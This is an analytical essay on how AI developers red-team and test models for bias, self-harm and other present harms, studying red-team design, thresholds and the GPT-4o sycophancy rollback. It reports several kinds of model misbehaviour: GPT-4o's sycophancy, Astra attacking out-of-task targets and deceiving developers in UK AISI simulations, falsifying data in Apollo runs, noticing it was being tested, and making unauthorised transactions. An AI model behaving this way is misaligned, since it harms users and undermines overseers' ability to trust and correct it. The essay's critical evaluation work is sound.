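OpenAI wrote that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries and that it had favoured people with a lot of higher education or industry experience. It thought this had probably influenced how the testers interpreted risks and how they tested the model's politics and values. Its recruitment also favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

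The testing also covered a limited range of harms. It concentrated on how the model portrayed groups of people and much less on whether it would treat them unequally in decisions about jobs, loans or public services. OpenAI prohibited the use of GPT-4 for high-risk government decisions, but that rule was not evidence of how the model would behave if someone broke it. Work by Obermeyer and others had already made unequal decisions a central concern of fairness research, so having fairness researchers on a red team does not guarantee that anyone tests for the harms that researchers in their field consider most serious.

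### GPT-4o

The red team for GPT-4o was larger and more international. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it had more than 100 members from 29 countries who spoke 45 languages. Their fields included fairness and bias, alignment, anthropology, sociology and child safety. They worked in four phases between early March and late June 2024. Ten people tested an early version of the model in the first phase, and 65 used the voice feature in the iPhone app in the last phase, much as a customer would.

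Speech created new ways to treat people unequally. A model might understand some accents better than others, or guess a speaker's race, religion or intelligence from their voice. OpenAI used the red team's material to design several of its measured tests, then compared an early version with the one it deployed:

| Problem | Early version | Deployed version |
|---|---|---|
| Responds properly when asked to infer personal traits from a voice | 60% | 84% |
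| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice when it should | 83% | 98% |
| Identifies a speaker when it may, for example from a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |

The first row combines two kinds of request. The model should refuse to guess traits that a voice cannot reveal, such as intelligence, and should answer questions about an accent cautiously. The 24-point improvement is the best-measured change on a fairness problem in the three cases, but the deployed version still gave the wrong kind of response about one time in six.

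OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o worked equally well for people with different voices. It trained the model on varied voices, then compared its performance on a few standard voices with its performance on 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries. The model did slightly worse on the varied samples, but not significantly. This is reassuring about accents in English under good conditions, but software generated the spoken questions from those samples, so the test did not cover background noise, people talking over each other or much of the variation in how real people speak.

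Red teamers noticed another problem that this test could not have detected. GPT-4o sometimes spoke languages other than English with a non-native accent. OpenAI listed this among the problems for which safeguards were still at an early stage or in development, and launched the voice feature anyway. The red team also found that the model occasionally began to imitate the user's voice, so OpenAI added a detector that ends the conversation when the model's voice changes. The company measured the detector's success at 100%, but acknowledged that it might cut off conversations in languages other than English more often than necessary.

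METR and Apollo Research, the usual outside testers, would almost certainly have missed the accent because their assessments focused on text and vision. METR gave GPT-4o 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and Apollo tested whether it was capable of scheming. Both assessments came after OpenAI had released the text version. The wider red team had begun in March, so for once the specialists in catastrophic risks came later. As with GPT-4 and Farsi, though, finding the accent called for people who spoke the languages, whether or not they had studied fairness.

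OpenAI also worked with outside researchers on tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, a clear improvement on a red team with one African member. An early observation that got less attention was that some testers used language suggesting an attachment to the model, such as "This is our last day together". OpenAI considered this apparently benign but worth studying further. Months later, the company withdrew an update because it had made GPT-4o too sycophantic.

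### Who chooses the topics and the testers

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI organises a round of external red teaming:

1. Internal teams choose the first areas to test. They consider early test results, the abilities they expect, past problems with content and the likely uses of the model. For each area they try to state who might harm whom, and how.
2. OpenAI selects people to suit those areas. It may also consider their education, gender, age, location and languages.
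3. It decides which version they receive. An early version without safeguards reveals the model's underlying risks, and a nearly finished one reveals what the safeguards fail to stop.
4. It gives them instructions and a way to use the model. Some may explore freely, while others get particular topics and a set format for reporting. They usually record the prompt, the model's answer and how serious they think the problem is.
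5. OpenAI compares the results with its own policies. If no policy covers a problem, the company decides whether to write one or to change how it wants the model to behave.
6. It turns useful prompts into automated tests that it can repeat on later models.

The outsiders can influence the agenda somewhat by widening the areas of testing or making them more specific. But OpenAI chooses the areas they start from, and in the fifth step it also decides what counts as a violation. If a fairness researcher reports a program for rating attractiveness by race as a serious harm even with a warning attached, OpenAI can decide that the warning is enough.

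The first step probably matters most for how much attention goes to bias. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI prioritised areas such as natural sciences, power-seeking and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Fairness was on GPT-4's list of fields but not among the priorities they name. Their current list of suggested questions covers bias in hiring and in access to education and credit, which the GPT-4 team largely left out.

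*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that who is on a red team determines which values and risks take priority, and that people targeted by a stereotype should help test for it. This can also harm them, because they have to provoke the model into insulting their own group and then judge the results. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the work can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups, and recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support.

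### Whether invited critics have any power

Some critics object that outside experts give a company legitimacy but get no power in return. The company can announce that fairness researchers tested its model, and readers may take this as approval. OpenAI is fairly open about this benefit. Ahmad and colleagues say red teaming can improve public trust and "the legitimacy of AI risk assessments." For GPT-4o, OpenAI published the names of red teamers, which lets readers check who took part but ties those people's reputations to a launch they had no authority to stop.

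The testers also had no one else to appeal to. When Sherwood News spoke to four of OpenAI's red teamers, no federal law governed such testing, and each company had its own approach. The Biden administration was still implementing its executive order on AI safety.

The three cases partly support the defense that OpenAI publishes its red teams' findings and sometimes acts on them. OpenAI limited the size of DALL-E 2's first release on its red team's advice, and GPT-4o became better at refusing to judge people by their voices. In the system cards, OpenAI disclosed biases it had not fixed and weaknesses in its selection of testers. Many of the GPT-4 testers Murgia interviewed thought the assessment had been rigorous, although one of them, Aviv Ovadya, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that this kind of testing needed to go further.

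Publication is a limited safeguard because the company chooses what to include. Pakzad's comparison of English and Farsi reached the public through a newspaper. Red teamers who can speak freely to journalists have some influence, but this does little for someone who wants a problem fixed before launch.

A researcher who refuses the invitation on these grounds can still test the model later. In 2025, Pakzad's nonprofit and 12 linguists from Respond Crisis Translation examined how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered questions that refugees and asylum seekers ask. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes tests in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish Sorani. The team could choose its own languages and questions. But refusing to join a company's red team means giving up the chance, however small, of getting a problem fixed before launch, and that seems unlikely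 to give fairness researchers more power.

A rule about what happens after a bad result would probably help fairness researchers more. By the time of GPT-4o, OpenAI had promised not to deploy a model that crossed its "high" risk threshold until safeguards had reduced the risk. The promise covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It did not cover bias, so no commitment prevented OpenAI from launching a voice feature that mishandled about one in six requests to infer personal traits. Outside testers could not enforce the promise on catastrophic risks, but they could at least cite it.

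Ahmad and colleagues themselves conclude that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. Setting a threshold for bias would be difficult. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Vox in 2022 that the industry had no standard way to measure bias. But for a single, well-defined behaviour such as inferring traits from a voice, OpenAI already had a measure and a score, and it could have named the score the model had to reach before launch.

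## Present-harm tests in the 2026 system cards

In 2024, OpenAI said users' attachment to GPT-4o needed further study. By September 2026, it had regular tests for emotional reliance, self-harm and teen safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results for what was then the company's most capable widely released model. But the card has no section on social bias, and none of the outside testers it names studied bias, self-harm or child safety. Its published thresholds cover only catastrophic risks.

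### What OpenAI tested in GPT-6 Astra

The table lists the tests for seven present harms, with two catastrophic risks at the end for comparison. The last column shows whether OpenAI has published a threshold at which it must add safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol is the model that Astra replaced.

| Harm | Test | Designed by | Run by | Result | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | None described | – | – | – | No |
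| Political bias | None described | – | – | – | No |
| Harm to under-18s | Difficult requests in six categories | OpenAI | OpenAI | Better than Sol in all six | No |
| Self-harm | Long simulated conversations, and chats with hidden warning signs | OpenAI | OpenAI | Better than Sol | No |
| Emotional reliance | Long simulated conversations | OpenAI | OpenAI | Better than Sol | No |
| Privacy loss | Office tasks in which the model might leak data | OpenAI | OpenAI | 4.5% leak rate (Sol: 8.8%) | No |
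| Fraud | Harmful requests to a model that can take actions | OpenAI | OpenAI | Better than Sol | No |
| Biological weapons | Virology troubleshooting questions | SecureBio | OpenAI | 55.8% correct | Yes, 31% |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on well-protected software in a laboratory | OpenAI | OpenAI | Broke into a browser and an operating system | Yes, "Critical" |

In most of the present-harm tests, "safe" means that the model followed OpenAI's own policies, so these tests cannot reveal that a policy is too permissive.

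#### Self-harm and emotional reliance

In some of the self-harm tests, no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI also runs long conversations with a simulated user who tries to draw out bad answers about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. Because the simulated user reacts to what the model writes, these tests can expose problems that appear only after many messages. OpenAI introduced such tests after GPT-4o's sycophancy showed they were needed.

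The score for a long conversation test is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, so many conversations can go wrong even when the score is high. If 98% of messages were safe and failures occurred independently, only about 36% of conversations with 50 replies would contain no unsafe message. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the true share higher, but the score alone isn't enough to calculate it. For a user at risk of suicide, one bad reply may matter more than the model's average compliance.

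#### Users under 18

The six categories for teenagers are sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, gore, self-harm, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. For example, the model should refuse romantic roleplay with a user under 18 and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

These rules apply only when OpenAI knows or predicts that the user is under 18, and OpenAI ran the tests with the protections switched on. The results therefore show how Astra treats teenagers whom the system has recognised, but not how it treats a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult. OpenAI does not report an error rate for its age predictions in the card.

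#### Privacy and fraud

Astra can send emails, make purchases and edit files, so it can harm people through its actions as well as its answers. OpenAI tested it in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With the default instructions about when to ask for approval, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%, compared with 7.4% for Sol. The tests were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. They also cover only the model's own mistakes, not deliberate misuse by users. On misuse, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than Sol did.

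The clearest example of present-harm testing affecting a release is dots, the always-on personal agents that OpenAI built on Astra and launched later that month. Red teamers from inside and outside the company posed as colleagues, shops and other agents to try to make a dot reveal private information. They found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and in how they asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote its confirmation policies and retested some of the scenarios before launch, but it continued to work on known vulnerabilities afterwards.

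This case shows that a present-harm finding can change a product without any published threshold. But the testers were "highly technical red-teamers deeply familiar with our models and systems", and the problem was also a security flaw that could deter business customers. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would respond as quickly to a finding about bias.

### Improvement on the previous model

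OpenAI presents most of its present-harm results as comparisons with Sol. It built many of the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, which is a sensible way to look for remaining problems but tends to overstate the next model's improvement. If two models each failed on 5% of difficult requests, but on different ones, a test made up mostly of the older model's failures would make the newer one look much safer. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It expected older models to score badly on these tests because it had designed the prompts to defeat them.

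GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models that OpenAI released on 22 September, provide a rough check. They did about as well as their predecessors on the difficult prompts and the long mental-health conversations. If the choice of cases guaranteed progress, they should have improved too, so Astra's improvement is probably real. The size of that improvement is harder to interpret, because OpenAI says these scores do not represent typical use and are generally not comparable between cards.

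Outsiders can rerun HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, but not tests built from private conversations. According to the Astra card, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores nineteen days after launch because it had misconfigured the original run. Only OpenAI would be able to see a similar mistake in a private test.

OpenAI has continued to expand its mental health tests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, added a section on a test called MentalHealthBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, moved the assessment of catastrophic risks close to the front. In the Astra card, that assessment had come after the sections on self-harm, teenagers and health.

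### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published two days before the Astra card, gives bias more prominence. It describes the results on usage policy, user wellbeing and bias as mixed, but Anthropic still released the model.

Anthropic's restrictions on access depend on other risks. The company releases the same underlying model in two forms. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

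The cards from earlier in the summer also prioritise catastrophic risks. For both Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic's summary begins with evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports no new concerning properties related to misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. So a worse result than the previous model's does not necessarily stop a release, even for the risks given most weight in these frameworks.

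In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness made up of 1,350 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A second model then judges whether the first helped both sides equally willingly, with equally detailed and well-argued answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The test can detect unequal treatment of two sides, but its designers have to decide which positions count as opposites and which topics matter. Those choices are likely to reflect the politics of the country where the designers live.

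By October 2025, OpenAI had its own test of political bias, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI reports no result from that test in the Astra card.

### The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering

The best-known test of social bias in system cards is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues at New York University published in 2022. Its 58,492 multiple-choice questions cover age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, social class and sexual orientation. Anthropic used it in its card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI used it in its card for GPT-5 in August 2025.

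BBQ tests whether a model falls back on a stereotype when it lacks information, and whether the stereotype misleads it when the answer is in the text. An invented item in the same format shows how this works:

| Version | Text | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A 22-year-old and a 78-year-old joined the chess club. | Who kept forgetting the rules? | Cannot be determined |
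| Clarified | The same sentence, followed by: The 22-year-old kept asking how the knight moves, while the 78-year-old explained it. | Who kept forgetting the rules? | The 22-year-old |

Other versions swap the two people's roles or ask who remembered the rules, so a model that always picks the first person, or always picks the older one, will not do well by accident.

#### Accuracy and bias scores

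Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The bias score measures which way a model leans when it names one of the two people. For the clarified questions the formula is:

bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers that name a person) − 1

A score of 0 means no lean either way, 100% means every such answer fits the stereotype, and −100% means every one goes against it. Suppose a model answers 100 clarified questions, and the stereotyped answer is correct for 50 of them. It gets those 50 right, but on the other 50 it wrongly gives the stereotyped answer four times. That makes 54 stereotyped answers out of 100, so its bias score is 8%.

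For the ambiguous questions, the result is multiplied by the model's error rate. If a model correctly answers "cannot be determined" 90 times out of 100, and eight of its ten wrong answers fit the stereotype, the first part of the calculation gives 60%. Multiplying by the 10% error rate gives a bias score of 6%.

#### Why models score near the ceiling

The models that Parrish and colleagues tested often relied on stereotypes when the text was ambiguous. Even when the text made the answer clear, they were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average if the right answer fitted a stereotype. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 answered more than 99% of the ambiguous questions and about 90% of the clear ones correctly, with bias scores within one percentage point of zero.

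Part of this improvement is real, because newer models read more carefully and are better at recognising when a text doesn't contain the answer. But the questions have been public since 2022, so models may have seen them in training. The format is also easy to recognise, and a model can do very well on the ambiguous half by learning to choose "cannot be determined" whenever the text names no culprit.

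High accuracy also makes the bias score for ambiguous questions almost meaningless. If a model gets 99.5% of them right, its score cannot exceed 0.5%, even if every mistake follows a stereotype. At that accuracy, BBQ can still show that a model has become much worse, but it can hardly distinguish two good ones.

#### What BBQ leaves out

Parrish and colleagues chose biases for BBQ that matter in English-speaking parts of the United States. It has no category for caste, for example, a major source of discrimination in India. Researchers who adapted BBQ for South Korea had to remove some items, change the targeted groups in others, and add categories that a translation of the American questions would have missed, such as region of origin and educational background.

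BBQ is also a reading test, so it does not measure whether a model ranks job applicants differently based on their names, writes weaker references for women or gives worse advice in Farsi. A nearly perfect score is therefore weak evidence about the unequal decisions that most concern fairness researchers.

The missing BBQ result in the Astra card may therefore be a small loss in itself. OpenAI could reasonably have retired the test, as it did two cybersecurity tests that models had mastered. But OpenAI explained why it retired the cybersecurity tests and reported results from others instead, while the card describes no replacement for BBQ.

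### Which results can affect a release

#### Thresholds for biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each category has a High and a Critical level, both with safeguard requirements. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

The cyber result changed how OpenAI handled Astra well before its release. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, restricted its internal use at first and monitored that use. It paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. For the launch, it added safeguards against misuse and limited the most sensitive cyber abilities to vetted users. An internal safety group then made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

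Crossing a threshold required OpenAI to take particular steps and justify its decision publicly, but it did not stop the release. For present harms, OpenAI mentions a "safety bar" that the underlying model must meet, but does not say what score would fall below it. Poor results may well have delayed earlier versions of a model without outsiders knowing.

#### A decline that did not count

On the under-18 tests, GPT-6 Luna improved on its predecessor in five categories and did worse in the sixth, self-harm. OpenAI called the decline statistically insignificant and released the model.

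That may have been the right decision, since a small difference can easily be chance. But "no statistically significant decline" is a weak standard, because larger declines can go undetected in smaller tests. Suppose a company tests two models on 400 prompts each, and the older one is safe 90% of the time. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the newer model's score would have to fall by more than four percentage points for the difference to count as significant. A stricter rule would require the company to show that a new model is not worse by more than a stated margin. This would give companies a reason to run larger tests.

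#### Whether a threshold for present harms is possible

Setting a threshold for self-harm or bias would involve a lot of judgment, but so does setting one for biology. The threshold for the virology questions is roughly the score that only the top fifth of 36 experts reached. OpenAI calls setting a threshold "difficult" for three newer tests of advanced biological design. It still chose preliminary values after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise them.

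OpenAI could use the same method with clinicians for self-harm and with fairness researchers for bias, even if they did not all agree.

The comparison has limits because the biology thresholds concern what a model can do, and OpenAI can respond by restricting who can use those abilities. A threshold for self-harm would concern how often the model behaves badly towards ordinary users, which vetting cannot solve. The remedy would usually be more training or a system that intervenes in risky conversations. Both take time, so a threshold for present harms might delay a launch more than the existing ones do. That potential delay would make the threshold useful, though it could also explain why companies avoid setting one.

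### Who tested Astra from outside

The outside testers OpenAI names were mostly specialists in security and catastrophic risks:

| Tester | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Misaligned behaviour and whether people can monitor it | Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 simulations |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs |
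| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Biological abilities and safeguards | The highest virology scores it had observed |
| Irregular, a security company | Hacking | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (Sol: 34) |
| Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security | Hidden instructions that hijack a model | 8.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts (Sol: 27.0%) |
| Four unnamed companies | Jailbreaks | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

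Gray Swan's work overlaps with present harms, because criminals can use hidden instructions to steal data or money. The rest of the list fits the critics' description of outside testing. The outsiders named in Anthropic's recent cards follow a similar pattern. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 credits the Center for AI Safety with help on a virology test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists a METR report on the model's abilities. The review also includes a section on malicious influence campaigns, so the November card does cover some present-day misuse.

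Testing for catastrophic risks does not necessarily affect a model's release either. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra faced very hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It sometimes wrote malicious code for an unrelated open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so UK AISI could not tell whether it would do the same in reality. OpenAI does not say that this result changed the model or its launch.

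### The argument from scarce time and access

A practical objection to adding fairness researchers is that testers already have too little time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and high-volume access with visible reasoning for only two. Depending on how long it was set to reason, Astra showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples. Given the short window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. UK AISI could not finish its tests of whether people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent.

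Secure access is also scarce. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of Astra without the usual refusals on biology, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. Anyone who stole or misused that version could do serious damage. Each additional organisation with such access needs vetting, secure equipment and support from OpenAI's staff. If OpenAI had to choose between giving Apollo a fourth day of access and giving a fairness researcher a first, someone mainly worried about catastrophe would have good reason to choose Apollo.

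But the two rarely need the same thing. A fairness researcher usually wants the version that customers will use, with its safeguards in place, because that version will affect people. BBQ, paired political prompts and simulated conversations about self-harm require only the ability to send messages and read the replies. This was enough for Anthropic to run its political test on the models of four competitors, which had no reason to give it special access.

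The computing costs are small too, and a few fairness tests would not noticeably reduce the computing power available to anyone else. At Anthropic's November price for Fable 5.2, running all of BBQ would cost about $120 if each question takes 150 tokens (short pieces of text) and each answer 20. If the model also writes 500 tokens of reasoning per question, the cost rises to around $1,300. By comparison, one measured part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or almost 23 years on a single processor.

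Other drawbacks are harder to dismiss. Before launch, even ordinary access means showing an unreleased product to more people, some of whom may be public critics of the company. Staff have to review the findings and decide how to respond, and a report on the last day may be too late for them to fix the problem. OpenAI writes that its jailbreak testers improved over several launches as they became familiar with its policies and systems, so a fairness team's first attempt would probably be its least useful. These are reasons to begin early and keep the same people involved, but they do not justify leaving present harms out of testing.

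Outsiders cannot test for some present harms with ordinary access. To test the protections for teenagers, they need accounts that the system treats as teenagers' and, ideally, a way to check how often it misjudges users' ages. OpenAI's most realistic tests use private conversations that it cannot simply hand over. Emotional reliance may take months to develop, and no test before launch can follow real users for that long. In these areas, outsiders would need the developer's help or would have to continue testing after release.

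Neither obstacle explains the gap on bias. OpenAI had access to Astra throughout its development and did not need an outsider's permission, a secure laboratory or much money to test it for bias and publish the result.

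## The GPT-4o sycophancy failure and the use of clinicians

OpenAI's regular tests for emotional reliance and mental health grew out of a failure in April 2025, when the company released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its checks, then withdrew it within days. The update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to seek people's approval at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who rate its answers, so that the answers look better without being better. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

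### How the update passed OpenAI's checks

OpenAI had made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers using several reward signals, and trains the model further to make high-scoring answers more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals largely determine how the finished model behaves.

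The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI also changed the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the week of the withdrawal, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

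The company then reviewed the update in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus questions about topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the launch |
| Hands-on testing | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some testers thought it seemed slightly off |
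| A/B test | Reactions of a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. The safety tests could block a launch, but they focused on malicious users, and a sycophantic model can harm someone who asks for advice in good faith. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this work part of the release process.

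The A/B test was a particularly poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings used in training. A model trained to win users' approval will naturally do well on such ratings.

The hands-on testers, experienced model designers at OpenAI, came closest to finding the problem. They spend time with each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective impressions justified holding back an update whose measured results were good. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call".

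The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Many users shared screenshots of the model's fawning replies, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

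OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Under that second policy, the April testers' unease would have had much more weight.

### The lawsuits over users' deaths

The rollback removed one update, but people continued to use GPT-4o, and the later lawsuits concern the model more broadly. In November, Fortune (2025) reported on seven suits brought on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously sycophantic. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported on a suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, which alleges that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions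 of her son, who killed her and then himself.

In February 2026, an order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought many of the California suits into one proceeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts twelve suits. The lawyers' motion describes eight of them, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the suits arise from GPT-4o.

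*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. The eight states allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims and tested its models too little. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to increase engagement and make users dependent. On the same day, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four private suits, one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

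In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI called the situations heartbreaking and asked people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant facts. It said it would make its case respectfully and continue to improve ChatGPT whatever happened in court. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), a federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a case over the Adams and Soelberg deaths. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

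The claims about internal warnings matter most for testing. If they are true, someone at OpenAI recognised the danger before GPT-4o was first released, a year ahead of the April update. The deaths alone cannot show what ChatGPT caused, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would have been in crisis anyway. The courts will need to examine the conversations and OpenAI's records.

### What the clinicians did

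The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. On 2 September the company announced that more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise it on mental health and help evaluate its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By late October more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had contributed, all from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries.

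OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's process. OpenAI first mapped the possible harms and began to measure them with tests, real conversations and user research. It then asked outside experts to review its definitions and policies, trained the model to respond better, and measured the results. It also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad responses in sensitive conversations.

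Each clinician did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal answers, analysing the model's answers, rating the safety of answers from different models, or giving general advice. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The improved model's reply takes the fear seriously but states plainly that no aircraft can do this. It also offers a calming exercise and suggests contacting a friend or a professional. A sycophantic model might well have agreed with the user.

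The work covered three areas. In the table, an inadequate response is one that does not fully meet OpenAI's standards or, in the clinicians' column, one that the clinicians judged undesirable.

| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Fall in inadequate responses in real use | Fall found by clinicians on difficult conversations | Automated test score, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
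| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

#### The reported improvement

The 65–80% fall that OpenAI announced is the company's estimate for real conversations, not the clinicians' finding, and it compares the GPT-5 model updated in October with the August version. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult prompts and found falls of 39–52%, but they compared the October model with GPT-4o. Because the two sets of figures have different baselines and cover different conversations, neither confirms the other.

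They agree on the direction, and the clinicians' judgment is the stronger evidence because it did not depend on an automated grader. But OpenAI did not publish the rates behind these percentages, so a 39% fall could mean that undesirable answers went from 50% of the total to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

The automated scores improved most on the two new tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that these tests, too, used cases that OpenAI's existing models had handled badly, which partly explains the low August scores. AI models graded the answers against OpenAI's policies, so a score of 97% on emotional reliance does not mean that clinicians would approve of 97% of the answers.

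#### How far the clinicians agreed

Clinicians who rated the same answer agreed on whether it was desirable 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" agreement. Some of this would happen by chance, since two clinicians who each approved of 70% of answers at random would still agree 58% of the time. With that as the baseline, the reported range would be about 0.31 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

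This leaves considerable room for professionals to disagree about what a chatbot should say to someone in distress. Even in OpenAI's published example of a good response to emotional reliance, the model encouraged the user to value other people, then asked what made talking to it feel easier. Platformer doubted that this was a good way to reduce someone's dependence. OpenAI used the clinicians' ratings despite their disagreements, so it would be inconsistent to reject fairness researchers' ratings merely because those researchers sometimes disagree.

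#### How many people are affected

Even small shares of ChatGPT's users represent many people. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the October shares still applied, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 1.35 million would have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and as many would show signs of heightened emotional attachment. The groups overlap, so their sum would count some people more than once.

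These estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose 0.15% of users belong to a group, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. More than two in five of the people it flags would be wrongly flagged. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve. The figures describe signs of distress among users and do not measure how many people ChatGPT made worse.

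### From research topic to release test

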